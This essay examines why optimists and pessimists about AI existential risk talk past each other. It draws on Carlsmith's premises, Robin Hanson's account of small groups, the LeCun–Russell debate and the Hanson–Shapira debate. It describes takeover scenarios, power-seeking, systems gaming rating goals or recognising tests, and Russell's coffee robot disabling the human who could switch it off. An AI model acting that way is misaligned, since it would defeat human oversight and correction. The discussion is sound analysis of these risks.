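# Why optimists and pessimists about AI risk talk past each other, and Robin Hanson's account of small groups with unusual views

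## What do optimists and pessimists about AI risk disagree about?

Pessimists about artificial intelligence (AI) expect it to end in disaster. They argue that sufficiently capable systems would escape human control and that humanity would never regain it. Optimists find this very unlikely, too distant to plan for, or confused. The dispute is nearly two decades old, and people on each side complain that the other side does not answer their actual arguments.

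Pessimists about AI risk think it fairly likely that advanced AI will kill or permanently disempower humanity. Critics reject that view, but only some of them are optimists, who expect AI to go well. Others expect it to disappoint or to do more ordinary kinds of harm. The best-known pessimist is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). One of his longest-standing critics is Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, who also has a theory of why the two sides so rarely engage with each other's arguments.

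An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A person's p(doom) is the probability they assign to AI causing such an outcome. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend.

### From capable machines to loss of control

One of the fullest statements of the pessimists' argument comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. It has six premises, and he judges each on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) is shorter and much gloomier. Boiled down, the argument they share runs roughly like this:

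1. Before long, people will build AI systems that make and carry out plans, and that outperform the best humans at work that brings power, such as science, engineering, strategy and persuasion.
2. Some of these systems will have goals that nobody intended, and those goals will give them reason to take power from people.
3. One such system, or many of them together, will outrun everyone who competes with it or tries to hold it back.
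4. People will not find and repair the fault in time.
5. Humanity will lose control of its future for good, and that will be a catastrophe.

Pessimists can hold premise 2 without believing that machines will turn evil. They rely on two ideas from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent system may want nothing that humans would value. Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different goals give an agent the same subgoals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares such agents to drivers who have many destinations but almost all stop for fuel. The danger it describes comes from indifference, because a system that wants the resources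 people live on can do them great harm without any ill will.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) splits the question of how a system could come to have the wrong goal into narrower claims, one of which concerns goal misgeneralisation. This happens when a system learns a goal that produces the intended behaviour throughout training but not once the system is in use. For example, a system that learned to earn good ratings would look just like one that learned to be helpful, until it found a way to get the ratings without helping. Carlsmith sees more reason to fear this than an ordinary malfunction, because a power-seeking agent would try to stop people from correcting the problem, whereas nuclear contamination is only hard to clean up.

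In the dramatic version of premise 3, called foom, one AI system improves itself so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world before anyone can react. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) describe the mechanism in *AI Survival Stories*: once AI systems reach a roughly human level, people can use them to improve AI, and each improvement speeds up the next. Carlsmith does not treat a sudden takeoff as essential. In his version, the power-seeking of many systems could add up without any one of them ruling the world.

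Estimates of the risk vary widely. Carlsmith put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 per cent in 2021, and at more than 10 per cent a year later. MIRI reports that its research leadership would put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments respond soon and aggressively. Part of the gap comes from multiplying the probabilities of the five premises above, which turns moderate disagreements about each premise into a large disagreement about the conclusion. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, ends up at about 33 per cent. Someone who gives each a 50 per cent chance ends up at about 3 per cent. Reaching 90 per cent takes about 98 per cent confidence in each premise.

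The estimates also differ because they measure different things. Carlsmith's estimate stops at 2070. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne look a few thousand years ahead, and they count humanity as lost if people can no longer make meaningful choices, but not if AI systems merely hold political power over them. Two people with the same expectations could give very different figures for p(doom) if they used different definitions.

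### Which premise each critic denies

Pessimists usually describe how AI could destroy humanity, and listeners naturally call the story speculative. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne instead ask how humanity might survive, and find four main ways: powerful AI could prove too hard to build, humanity could ban the research, powerful systems could have harmless goals, or people could reliably detect and disable the harmful ones. They compare these to slices of Swiss cheese because each could fail, but humanity needs only one to work.

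They argue that an optimist who rules out any significant risk must be unreasonably confident in these stories. If each of the four has a 50 per cent chance of failing, even when the others have failed, p(doom) is about 6 per cent. For it to be below 1 per cent, each story would have to work a little more than two times in three. That is not absurd on its face, so the charge of overconfidence depends on how convincing one finds their objections to each story.

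Some critics deny that dangerously capable AI is near. They may think that intelligence is a bundle of separate abilities, which need not add up to one quantity that engineers can keep increasing. Or they may have seen earlier excitement come to nothing. Hanson told Hanania in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* (2023) that bursts of alarm about automation have come about every thirty years since the 1930s, and that he left graduate school for Silicon Valley during the one in the early 1980s. He said at the time of the interview that ChatGPT was not close to human. Cappelen and his co-authors reply to such critics that talent and money are pouring into the field, and that systems of roughly human ability could be dangerous without being superintelligent.

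Someone who expects a worldwide ban also denies premise 1, but for a political reason, and may agree with the pessimists about everything else. MIRI itself thinks an aggressive enough policy could prevent the catastrophe. The usual objection is that every country and company would benefit from continuing while the others stop.

Other critics accept that very capable AI is coming but doubt that it would have dangerous goals. Hanson told Hanania that almost all useful computer systems are specialised tools, and that anyone who worries about AI with goals can use AI without them. MIRI thinks this option will not last, because solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same as pursuing a goal, so people who want AI that can solve such problems would have to use AI with goals.

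The critics of premise 3 expect there to be many AI systems of comparable ability. Hanson often observes that an ordinary corporation is already a kind of superintelligence, far more capable than any one person, and that corporations improve themselves without taking over the world. A million comparable AI systems would likewise have to take one another into account. This is a serious objection to foom, but a much weaker one to Carlsmith's version, since many systems could in principle disempower people together.

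Whether people could correct the fault in time depends heavily on how fast AI advances. Hanson explained the pessimists' worry to Hanania with the case of a new housekeeper. An employer who can say "no, that's not what I meant" soon gets roughly what he wants, but one who must write down every instruction in advance and can never amend them does not. Foom would put humanity in the second employer's position, which is why people who expect it have little faith in learning from mistakes. Critics who expect gradual change think ordinary testing and repair will be enough. Cappelen and his co-authors object that ever more powerful systems need ever more reliable safeguards, and that there are limits to how reliable people can make anything.

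A critic may also accept that AI will replace humanity but deny that this would be bad. Another may accept each premise but question whether the conclusion follows. *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a post on the forum LessWrong about a paper in the philosophy journal *Ratio*, reconstructs the argument from two claims: that superintelligence is possible and would escape human control, and that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. It suggests that "intelligence" has a different meaning in each claim. If so, the conclusion would not follow even if both claims were true.

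The pessimists' critics also disagree with one another. A critic who thinks AI will remain a set of tools, with no purposes of its own, must think that a critic who looks forward to AI descendants is deeply mistaken about what AI will be. A pessimist who finds that "the critics" keep changing their story may just be hearing from different critics. Their objections don't cancel out just because they conflict. The pessimists' argument fails if either critic is right, so someone who can't tell which one is right may reasonably give some weight to both.

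### Where Hanson stands

Hanson doubts nearly every premise to some degree, and yet he accepts a good part of the conclusion.

Hanania asked Hanson how likely it was that Yudkowsky was "completely right" and that disaster would come in the near future. Hanson said "less than 1%". In his introduction, Hanania describes this as the chance that a fast AI takeoff ends the world. The figure covers only that scenario in the near future, so it is not Hanson's overall p(doom). His main reason was that history contains nothing like a single small system suddenly outgrowing everything else.

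In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), an essay for the magazine Quillette, Hanson instead expects many organisations to supply many AI systems, change to be fast but mostly gradual, and law and competition to push makers towards systems that behave well. When alignment fails, the makers and their customers suffer most of the harm, so they have good reason to monitor and test. The worst failures resemble a military coup, or managers stealing from a firm's owners, and seldom threaten the rest of the world. For failures that might, he would extend liability law and perhaps require insurance. He also cares less than pessimists do about what AI systems value. He told Hanania that someone retiring to a foreign country should ask whether the people there obey the law before asking whether they have similar values.

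In the essay, Hanson acknowledges that if AI took over the economy suddenly, people who live on wages would lose most of their wealth, and without charity or insurance most humans might starve. He also grants that a coalition of AI systems and their allies could seize everyone else's property and leave most humans dead. But he thinks fear of punishment, and of becoming the next victim, deters such seizures among AI systems much as it does among people.

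In the longer run, Hanson expects artificial descendants to replace humanity anyway. In the interview where he gave the figure of less than 1 per cent, he said this would happen "relatively soon". These descendants would be made in factories from explicit designs, competition would continue to shape them, and their values would probably differ from ours. He called this his "doom side". In Info-Tech's interview *Robin Hanson*, recorded about ten years after his book *The Age of Em*, he still predicts that more capable successors will come to dominate, as farmers replaced foragers. The book describes a world of "ems", computer emulations of individual human brains, and he now fears that this world will come later than he had hoped. He cares little whether the future shares his values. He mainly wants it to be large and full of beings who find their lives about as meaningful as most humans have.

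That outcome could well count as doom under the definition in *AI Survival Stories*, which covers thousands of years and includes the disappearance of humans. Carlsmith has a narrower outcome in mind. He assumes that people want to avoid disempowerment *imposed* on them by systems they have lost control of, but not that humans ought to keep power in every case, so a slow and lawful handover might not count as doom for him. Hanania called Hanson much more optimistic than Yudkowsky, but described the successors as "our deformed and misshapen descendants". Whether Hanson counts as an optimist depends almost entirely on premise 5.

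Hanson also disagrees with pessimists about timing. In 2019 he told AI Impacts, in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, because people would know more later. In 2023 he gave Hanania much the same advice: save resources, watch for a concrete version of the problem, and be ready to act when it appears. A person could accept all five premises and still agree with him about timing.

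### Three kinds of reply

Critics differ in which premise they doubt and in how they answer. Suppose a pessimist warns that a company's new AI system has learned to seek good ratings, though nobody intended this, and that it will seize power once doing so becomes the surest way to get them.

A dismissal, such as "You have watched too many films," rejects the view or the people who hold it without argument. A general reply argues that claims of this sort are unlikely to be true. A critic might say, "People have predicted for two hundred years that machines would turn on their makers, and it hasn't happened, so I need a great deal of evidence to believe it this time." That answer doesn't depend on how anyone trains an AI system. A specific reply disputes a stated premise or inference. A critic might say, "You assume that nobody can tell before release whether the system's goal is to please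 the rater or to help the customer. But the company tests it in cases where those goals require different things, so the difference would show."

The labels describe the form of a reply, not its quality. The specific reply just given fails if the system can recognise a test and behave accordingly, while a general reply can be strong enough to settle a matter. An author may also use several kinds of reply at once. In the Quillette essay, Hanson suggests that part of the fear of AI is probably prejudice, from people who recoil from the idea of a metal mind. Taken alone, that is close to a dismissal, but he surrounds it with pages of economic argument, some of it aimed at particular claims about AI values and AI revolts.

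People talk past each other when one answers a claim that the other did not make, or answers at a different level of detail. A critic who thinks that refuting foom also refutes Carlsmith is answering a claim that Carlsmith did not make. A pessimist who tries to persuade Hanson that AI will one day surpass humans makes the same mistake, because Hanson has believed that for years. A mismatch in the level of detail is harder to notice, because both people may be right. The pessimist with the ratings example describes how training can instil the wrong goal, and the general reply is that there have been two centuries of false alarms. These claims don't contradict each other, so each person can think that the other dodged the point. Hanson thinks this is what usually happens when a small group works out an unusual view in detail and takes it to the wider world.

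## What does Hanson say happens when a small group holds an unusual view?

Hanania opened his 2023 interview with Hanson by asking for the main argument against AI pessimism. He admitted that until recently he hadn't known the view had smart critics. Before giving his objection, Hanson described how disputes of this kind usually go, whatever the topic.

### How the quarrel develops

Hanson said that most people have default views about the world, its history and its future. A smaller group comes to a contrary view that looks unlikely on broad grounds. Its members, the insiders, work it out in detail. They introduce terms and concepts, hold meetings, and invite one another to speak. When they eventually take the view to everyone else, they want to talk about the details. The outsiders want to know whether the idea makes sense at all, and the insiders are upset that nobody answers their specific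 points.

The insiders' annoyance can be more than hurt feelings. Hanson (2013), in *Foom Debate, Again*, quoted Yudkowsky's complaint about what he calls "reference class tennis". A reference class is the set of similar cases that someone uses to judge a new one. Yudkowsky objected that the possible analogies are endless and that everyone brings a different one. He had come across someone who argued that evolution will continue as long as the laws of physics apply, so the future will be as bloody as nature has always been. An insider who has spent years on the mechanics of self-improving software can do little to answer such an argument except offer another analogy.

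Some outsiders respond to the idea. A few are famous and dismiss it with a remark, while others are less prominent but look at the material more closely. Hanson told Hanania that insiders are much more interested in the famous ones. Any mention by somebody famous is news to them, and when that person plainly doesn't know the details, the dismissal seems to confirm that the insiders are right and everyone else is neglecting them.

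Suppose a Nobel laureate in physics tells a conference that anyone worried about AI can unplug it. In the same week, an unknown lecturer publishes forty pages on why a system trained on customer ratings would not come to seek ratings for their own sake. The pessimists have answered the laureate's point many times, while the lecturer may have found a real mistake in their argument. If Hanson is right, the pessimists will spend the month on the laureate and become surer that their critics haven't done the reading. They will be right about the laureate, but wrong to judge the opposition by its most famous members and conclude that no better objection exists.

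Hanson had made part of this complaint to AI Impacts in 2019. In that version, a high-status person makes a careless quip on a panel, and the pessimists rush to send him messages and find people to explain the complications to him. In the 2023 version, they take comfort from the famous critic instead. They may well do both, but comfort is hard to observe, while attempts to correct someone leave letters and published replies that a researcher can count.

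He also told AI Impacts that he and Yudkowsky had debated early on, but that once Yudkowsky and others had funding and recognition, they stopped engaging critics and pursued their own work. Hanson granted that this "makes some sense". A group has to persuade sceptics until it has money, and then it mainly has to find people who already agree and can do the work. That would explain why they stopped engaging critics, even if they weren't seeking status.

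### The comparison with 9/11 truthers

Hanson gave Hanania the example of 9/11 truthers, who believe that people inside the American government planned the attacks of 11 September 2001 or let them happen. Truthers want to discuss a particular building, time or piece of testimony, while outsiders mostly discuss whether such a plot is at all plausible.

Hanson's comparison of the pessimists with the truthers is apt as a comparison of two conversations. It doesn't imply that the pessimists are cranks or that their evidence is as bad as the truthers', and Hanson claimed neither. But nearly everyone who hears the example already thinks the truthers are wrong, and listeners who aren't careful will judge the pessimists more harshly as a result. Hanson could have illustrated the same behaviour with a group that later won the argument.

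The two groups also want to discuss different kinds of details. Truthers make claims about a past event, so investigators can check them against the steel, the film and the witnesses. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology spent years studying why the towers fell, and published responses to the theory that explosives brought them down. Pessimists are making a forecast, and many of their details are steps in an argument about how training and competition will work. Researchers can test some of those steps on existing AI systems, but they can't examine physical evidence from a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

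Hanania raised another difference, saying that many people come to accept the pessimists' ideas despite their doubts, and that the really smart people in Silicon Valley are not joining other doomsday movements. An outsider can use this evidence without learning the details of the argument. It is far from decisive, because clever people also share fashions, but it does set the pessimists apart from the truthers. Hanania then asked for the weakest link in the argument, and Hanson took up that question without addressing the point about who believes the argument.

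It is also unclear how small the group is. Hanson complained to AI Impacts that only a tiny share of the world's people take AI risk seriously, but a huge share of the people who think seriously about the future do. He contrasted the hundred or so experts a subject might need with the "100,000 fans" who shout about this one. Someone who enters futurism is therefore likely to find the pessimists' view treated as normal. Among futurists, Hanson holds the unusual view.

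### What he wanted pessimists to answer

Near the end of the 2019 conversation, Hanson suggested questions for AI Impacts to put to the people it interviewed after him.

Hanson wanted pessimists to set aside everything they knew except how the matter looked from outside, and then say whether they would still expect human-level AI soon. He guessed that most would admit the case didn't look compelling from there. He thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and he was speaking more than three years before the release of ChatGPT. An outsider who has watched AI since then might well expect human-level AI soon. So the view from outside can change a great deal, even if outsiders never read the insiders' arguments.

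Hanson also asked which outsiders should find the evidence compelling, and whether it should persuade, say, a chemist or a specialist in business ethics that AI is a grave danger. Asya Bergal, one of his interviewers, replied that the arguments about how dangerous AI would be looked more like economics than technical AI research. She saw no particular reason to give extra weight to the people who worked on them, except that they had thought about the matter a little more than others. Hanson, an economist, said that in that case they should bring the arguments to economists for criticism.

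Bergal's answer weakens the insiders' complaint a good deal. She said the arguments existed vaguely in people's heads, and that these people didn't even claim to have written them down as fully worked-out models. Earlier in the conversation, she had mentioned that some in the community thought people with concrete models should perhaps not publish them, especially if the models implied that AI was coming very soon. Outsiders can't be blamed for failing to answer an argument that nobody has published. They have less of an excuse now, because Carlsmith set out his six premises two years later and others have followed.

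Hanson's last question was whether the believers hold their view for the same reasons. He had recently run a Twitter poll that offered four reasons why democracy is good, and the votes were spread fairly evenly. He wanted to ask each pessimist what percentage of the others believed in the risk for the same reason they did. If most of them think their own reason is unusual, he argued, they share a conclusion but have no common argument for it, so outsiders must decide whether to trust the people who hold it.

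That seems too strong. Several independent reasons for a conclusion can support it better than one, since refuting one leaves the rest standing.

 

Hanson's case is stronger if the believers influenced one another, as people who attend the same meetings often do. Debate is also frustrating when pessimists have different reasons, because a critic who refutes one reason will keep meeting pessimists who say they never relied on it.

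### Who keeps writing

Hanania put another idea to Hanson, which he said came from one of Hanson's essays. Some people looked at the alignment problem, decided it wasn't such a big deal, and wrote no more about it. Those who thought it was a big deal became rather obsessed, and they are the people everyone hears from.

He didn't name the essay, but the closest match among those he listed is *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (Hanson, 2022), which is worded more cautiously. In it, Hanson conceded that most people who write about AI risk don't share his views. He suggested that he may be closer to most of those who considered taking up the subject and "found better things to do", and added that advocates have far more resources available to them than sceptics do. He also allowed for a less flattering explanation, that the others understand something he has missed.

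The effect could be large. Suppose 1,000 people spend a weekend studying the arguments for AI risk, and 200 are convinced. Half of those 200 go on to write about the subject, but only one in twenty of the other 800 do, which makes 100 pessimists and 40 critics. A newcomer who counts authors will find that about seven in ten accept the view, although four in five of the people who studied the arguments rejected it.

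So agreement among most people who write about AI risk is weak evidence that the arguments persuade most people who consider them. The 800 may still be wrong, since they spent only a weekend on the question and some of the 100 have spent their careers on it. The effect also has no bearing on whether any particular argument is sound.

It may, however, cause problems when combined with the insiders' preference for answering famous critics. A careful reader who publishes an objection and gets no answer has good reason to work on something else. The insiders then see few careful critics and conclude that careful people agree with them.

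### Describing the quarrel and judging the view

Hanson made two claims in a single answer to Hanania, and they are easy to hear as one argument. He first described how a quarrel follows when a group's view *looks* unlikely to outsiders. He then judged that the pessimists' view really is unlikely, given how the world has changed in the past. He has defended that judgment separately on the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless, where he went through the assumptions behind foom one by one, and in *Foom Update* (Hanson, 2022), which called the scenario unlikely but not impossible. Someone could accept his description of the quarrel and still reject his judgment, because groups that were right have had much the same quarrel.

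Continental drift is a famous example. In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and later moved apart. He and a few supporters, such as the South African geologist Alexander du Toit, gathered detailed evidence, including coastlines that fit together, matching fossils and rocks on both sides of the Atlantic, and traces of ancient ice in places that are now hot. Many geologists replied to the idea as a whole. In the papers from a 1926 symposium in New York, Rollin Chamberlin of the University of Chicago repeated a remark that anyone who believed Wegener would have to forget seventy years of geology and start again.

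Others did address the details. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys correctly argued that the forces Wegener had suggested were far too weak to move continents. But the continents had moved, and in the 1960s evidence from the sea floor convinced most geologists of this within a few years.

Cold fusion had the opposite outcome. In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a tabletop apparatus near room temperature. Physicists objected that this contradicted what they knew about nuclei, and many laboratories tried and failed to reproduce the result. That November, a panel advising the US Department of Energy found the evidence unpersuasive. A small group kept working on the subject and held its own international conferences from 1990. Many of its members came to call the subject "low-energy nuclear reactions".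 A second government review in 2004 reached much the same conclusion. In 2019 a team funded by Google reported in *Nature* that it had found no evidence of the effect.

Cold fusion fits Hanson's description better than continental drift does, since Wegener's supporters were scattered and had no conferences of their own. Some outsiders examined the details in both cases, so Hanson has described a tendency at most. But outsiders made the same general objection to both claims, that accepting them would mean giving up too much established science. This led them to the right answer on cold fusion and the wrong one on continental drift. Groups that are right and groups that are wrong can both sincerely complain that nobody will look at their evidence, so hearing that complaint from AI pessimists should hardly change anyone's estimate of the risk.

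Hanson's own example of a mistaken group, which he gave to AI Impacts, is less clear-cut. He said that enthusiasts for space colonisation have been saying for fifty years that now is the time, and have been consistently wrong. He thinks it could happen eventually, so by his account their mistake is about the date. He worried that people who have heard the call too often will ignore it when the time really comes, and that AI risk has the same problem. Repeated false alarms would help explain why outsiders dismiss a view so quickly, but they wouldn't show that the next alarm is false.

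### A critic describing his own treatment

Hanson gave this account in conversation. He didn't study a sample of small groups, count their replies to critics, or compare them with larger groups. He is also one of the neglected critics he describes, so he has a motive to blame the neglect on other people's failings.

Hanson has grounds for feeling neglected. When Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out, Hanson read it and a few dozen reviews. Only two of the reviews mentioned his main objection, and Bostrom hardly touched on it in 300 pages. Hanson remarked that this made him look like the one with the problem. In 2022 he wrote that it seemed years since anyone in the AI risk conversation had engaged with him.

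But some pessimists have engaged with Hanson's arguments. Alignment Forum's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* records a long exchange of blog posts in 2008 and a live debate in 2011. In 2013 MIRI published these as a book, together with a technical report by Yudkowsky on how fast an AI system might improve itself. Later, *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* responded to a new summary of Hanson's position. Its author, who had long sided with Yudkowsky, expressed great respect for Hanson but wasn't persuaded.

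The silence may also have a cause unrelated to status. In *Linkpost*, a LessWrong discussion of the 2022 essay, one reader felt little motivation to engage with Hanson, objecting that he was giving his own argument for safety instead of addressing the arguments for risk. This is the insiders' usual complaint about critics, though Hanson thinks of himself as a careful one. He gave it some support by admitting in the essay that he had read only a small fraction of what people had written on the subject since the early debates. He knows the 2008 argument about foom as well as anyone, but people who work on newer arguments may see him as another outsider with a general reply.

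### What should be true if Hanson is right

Hanson didn't list any predictions, but at least four follow from what he said.

If Hanson is right, outsiders will mostly dismiss the view or reply in general terms, and will seldom dispute a stated premise. To test this, a researcher would need a fair sample of critics, not just famous ones, because Hanson expects famous critics to be unusually dismissive. If ordinary critics who have heard the argument usually name the premise they reject, Hanson is wrong about them.

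If Hanson is right, we should expect insiders to answer a famous critic before a careful one. A fair test would compare critics whose objections are about equally good, or a famous critic who has a poor objection with an obscure critic who has a good one. Even then the motive would be uncertain, because a group that cared only about the truth might still answer the famous critic first if more people had heard him.

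We would also expect the group to be fairly closed. Its members would mostly read, cite and invite one another, use terms that outsiders don't know, and seldom ask specialists in other fields to check their reasoning. Long exchanges with well-informed critics would be evidence against this, particularly if they continued after the group gained money and recognition.

Finally, discussing the details should change few minds. If outsiders doubt the whole idea, a better answer about one part of it will leave most of their doubt in place. This prediction doesn't depend on Hanson's broader theory of why people disagree. Pessimists who believe that critics simply haven't understood the argument should instead expect many critics to become more worried if they go through it properly.

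## Why do the two sides so often answer different questions?

Hanson traces the problem to a small group facing a large and mostly uninterested public. But people of equal standing who know each other's arguments also talk past each other. In 2019 Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued online with Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, about whether machines would try to stop people from switching them off. Yoshua Bengio, who had recently shared the Turing Award with LeCun, tried to keep them on one question, but the three often answered claims that the others had not made.

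### The robot that fetches coffee

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the exchange, which began when LeCun posted an opinion piece he had written with the neuroscientist Tony Zador. They argued that people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate, and that intelligence alone produces no such drive. A reader named Elliot Olds replied with the instrumental convergence argument that an AI system told to make money on the stock market would resist attempts to shut it down.

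Russell made the point with a toy model in which a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell said the best plan always includes pressing the button, though nobody gave the robot any hatred, ambition or survival instinct.

Suppose the coffee is worth 1, and *p* is the chance that the human switches the robot off before it delivers. The robot gets 1 − *p* on average if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it, so pressing is better however small *p* is. But if pressing carries a penalty *c*, perhaps because other humans may retaliate or because the designers subtract points for hurting people, the robot gains by pressing only when *p* is greater than *c*.

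Russell had answered the opinion piece directly by asserting that a machine can have a reason to disable people without any drive to dominate them. Zador questioned whether switching off the human was the best solution, since humans might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. Russell replied that he had only described the model as he defined it. Both were right, because Russell had shown that such a motive can exist, and Zador was asking how often it would prevail in the real world.

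Zador added that an all-powerful robot wouldn't need to kill anybody, since it could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that this was one of the things he wanted to avoid. Zador was disputing that the robot would kill people, while Russell also cared whether people could still turn it off.

Before Zador joined in, Bengio had asked LeCun what he made of Russell's point, and LeCun had given five replies:

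- The robot's wish to survive disappears once it has delivered the coffee.
- Nobody sensible would give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards.
- Nobody competent would leave themselves no way to add safeguards later.
- Even a superintelligent machine has a physical body, which people can attack.
- A second machine, built only to neutralise the first, would win if it had similar computing power.

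Russell had defended half of premise 2 of the five-premise argument, that a system's goal can give it reason to take power. LeCun didn't deny this in any of these replies. He more or less granted it in his remark about delivery, since a wish that disappears on delivery must have existed before. In the other replies, he disputed the rest of premise 2, that people will build systems with dangerous goals they didn't intend, and then premises 3 and 4, that people would be unable to correct such a system and that it would win a fight. He compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes will kill people, which is true but only matters if somebody leaves out the brakes.

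Russell also left points unanswered. He called the proposed defences "frankly terrifying" and joked that the gun lobby would approve, but it was Bengio who gave an argument against them, that the defending machines could also have the wrong goals. LeCun argued that subgoals are much weaker than built-in drives, because otherwise solitary animals such as orangutans would try to dominate others. That at least addressed the right premise, but nobody in the thread responded to it.

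The two men came closest to a shared question when they discussed Facebook. Russell said companies give machines the wrong goals all the time, citing software that chooses posts to maximise clicks. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years before their discussion. Russell thought this proved his point, because the company had put the wrong goal into a very powerful system. LeCun found the story unremarkable, because bad effects had appeared and people had corrected them. The episode supports Russell's claim that people choose bad goals and LeCun's claim that they can correct them. But unlike Russell's coffee robot, Facebook's software wasn't trying to prevent the correction.

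Towards the end, LeCun identified what might be their real disagreement, the risk that people will inadvertently build a system with enough power to threaten humanity's existence and a bad goal that they can't change. This is close to a crux, a belief that would change a person's conclusion if it changed. Bengio replied directly that more powerful agents can exploit mistakes in their goals more easily and that those mistakes do more damage, so people have less time to react.

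The AI researcher Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, criticizes the debate in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*. He argues that the participants should have debated how likely seeking power is to be the best course, given a particular environment and their beliefs about the system's possible goals. That question would have covered both Zador's retaliation and LeCun's safeguards, since both change how often the robot gains by pressing the button. The participants would still have needed to find out what goals engineers actually produce.

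### What each person imagines AI can do

Safeguards are a good answer to concerns about AI risk if the AI system can't remove them. That depends on how capable the system is, and people often argue about safeguards without saying what sort of system they have in mind.

The essay *What Are the Real Questions in AI?* compares two forecasts from 2023. In August, the economist Tyler Cowen guessed that advanced AI would add between a quarter and half a percentage point to annual economic growth in the United States. In October, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a 15 per cent chance that by 2030 an AI system would be able to build a Dyson sphere, a vast structure that would capture the sun's entire energy output. Someone who expects Cowen's AI will think Christiano's precautions are absurd. The essay suggests that many apparent clashes of values come from unstated assumptions about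 how capable AI will become.

Cowen's and Christiano's forecasts don't contradict each other, and one person could hold both. Cowen gave his best guess, while Christiano gave the chance of an extreme outcome that he himself thought unlikely. But when one person asks what will probably happen and another asks which disasters have a real chance of happening, they can exchange correct answers for years without settling their disagreement.

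Hanson's two-hour debate in 2024 with Liron Shapira, a pessimist who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, had a similar problem. In *Robin Hanson & Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, Shapira (2024) put his p(doom) at around 50 per cent and Hanson's at less than 1 per cent. Shapira had read nearly everything Hanson had written about AI doom and had practised stating Hanson's position beforehand, so any misunderstanding on his part can't have come from a lack of preparation.

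Those two figures describe different events. In *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, Shapira explains that Hanson multiplies the probabilities of seven assumptions. An initially weak system must improve by many orders of magnitude, and do so across many kinds of task. It must have goals and act on them, escape its makers' control, and come to have different values from theirs. People must fail to stop it, and other AI systems must fail to notice and oppose it. If each assumption has a 50 per cent chance and they are independent, the chance that all seven hold is less than 1 per cent. Doom in Shapira's sense requires only that AI outmanoeuvre humanity, stop obeying it and pursue something other than human values. This could take years or even decades.

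Shapira objected that anyone can make a claim look unlikely by breaking it into enough parts, and that Hanson's own optimism also depends on many things going right. Hanson answered that Shapira would have to name an underlying event that made the seven assumptions come true together. That was a reasonable demand, and Shapira met part of it in his later commentary. He wrote that if a system had improved by orders of magnitude and had the wrong goals, people had probably already failed to monitor it. Such dependence can greatly change the combined probability. If two of the seven assumptions have a 50 per cent chance each, and the other five each become 90 per cent likely once those two hold, the chance that all seven hold rises to about 15 per cent.

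### Corporations as superintelligences

In the debate, Shapira's example of disaster was a future chatbot that gives a business owner a program to make money. The owner runs it, and it does things the owner never wanted and can no longer stop. Hanson asked why this would be worse than taking advice from a human consultant, which also sometimes goes wrong. He said some projects would fail, but everyone else would have AI systems to protect them. Hanson was answering a claim that the AI might give bad advice, when Shapira had claimed that nobody could stop the program.

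Hanson then brought up corporations, which he counts as superintelligences already. They can far outperform any individual at designing a product or an advertisement, and they try to trick people into buying bad products and taking bad jobs. People survive because corporations compete with one another, and he asked why AI systems couldn't work the same way.

Shapira replied that a corporation doesn't destroy the world for another dollar because it knows that others would push back. He argued that an AI system with far more "optimization power", his term for the ability to find plans that achieve a goal, would know that humans could no longer push back. Hanson replied that corporations *already* have vastly more optimization power than any of us.

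Hanson and Shapira use "superintelligent" to mean different things. Hanson means anything that far outclasses one person. In his commentary, Shapira describes something that can copy itself a billion times, with each copy much better than the best human at everything. He expects it to produce a century's worth of theoretical physics the moment someone turns it on. By June 2026, in *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity*, he was calling it "Godlike". People have coped fairly well for centuries with superintelligence in Hanson's sense, but nobody has ever encountered the kind Shapira describes.

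Hanson claimed that competition restrains very capable organisations, and Shapira replied that future AI systems would not be comparable to them. Hanson never accepted that there would be such a gap, and an analogy with corporations can't rule one out.

Shapira could have given a better reply. Competition among corporations benefits ordinary people in large part because corporations need customers and workers. Elsewhere in the commentary, Shapira observes that the horse population stopped growing along with the human economy once people no longer needed horses for transport. If AI systems had as little use for people, competition might protect the systems from one another without helping us. Hanson would have had to answer this argument, because the problem would exist even if no single system was godlike.

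When Hanson repeated his advice that a traveller should ask whether people obey the law, Shapira brought up his grandfather's family, who were Jews in Poland. Hanson agreed that laws can change suddenly, and said that somebody retiring abroad must look further ahead than somebody visiting for a week. Shapira wrote afterwards that he should have made clear that Poland stood for the whole world, with nowhere else to go. Hanson's point about choosing a destination didn't address that situation, though he also had a more general answer, that humans and AI systems should share legal, financial and political systems so that they have ties to each other.

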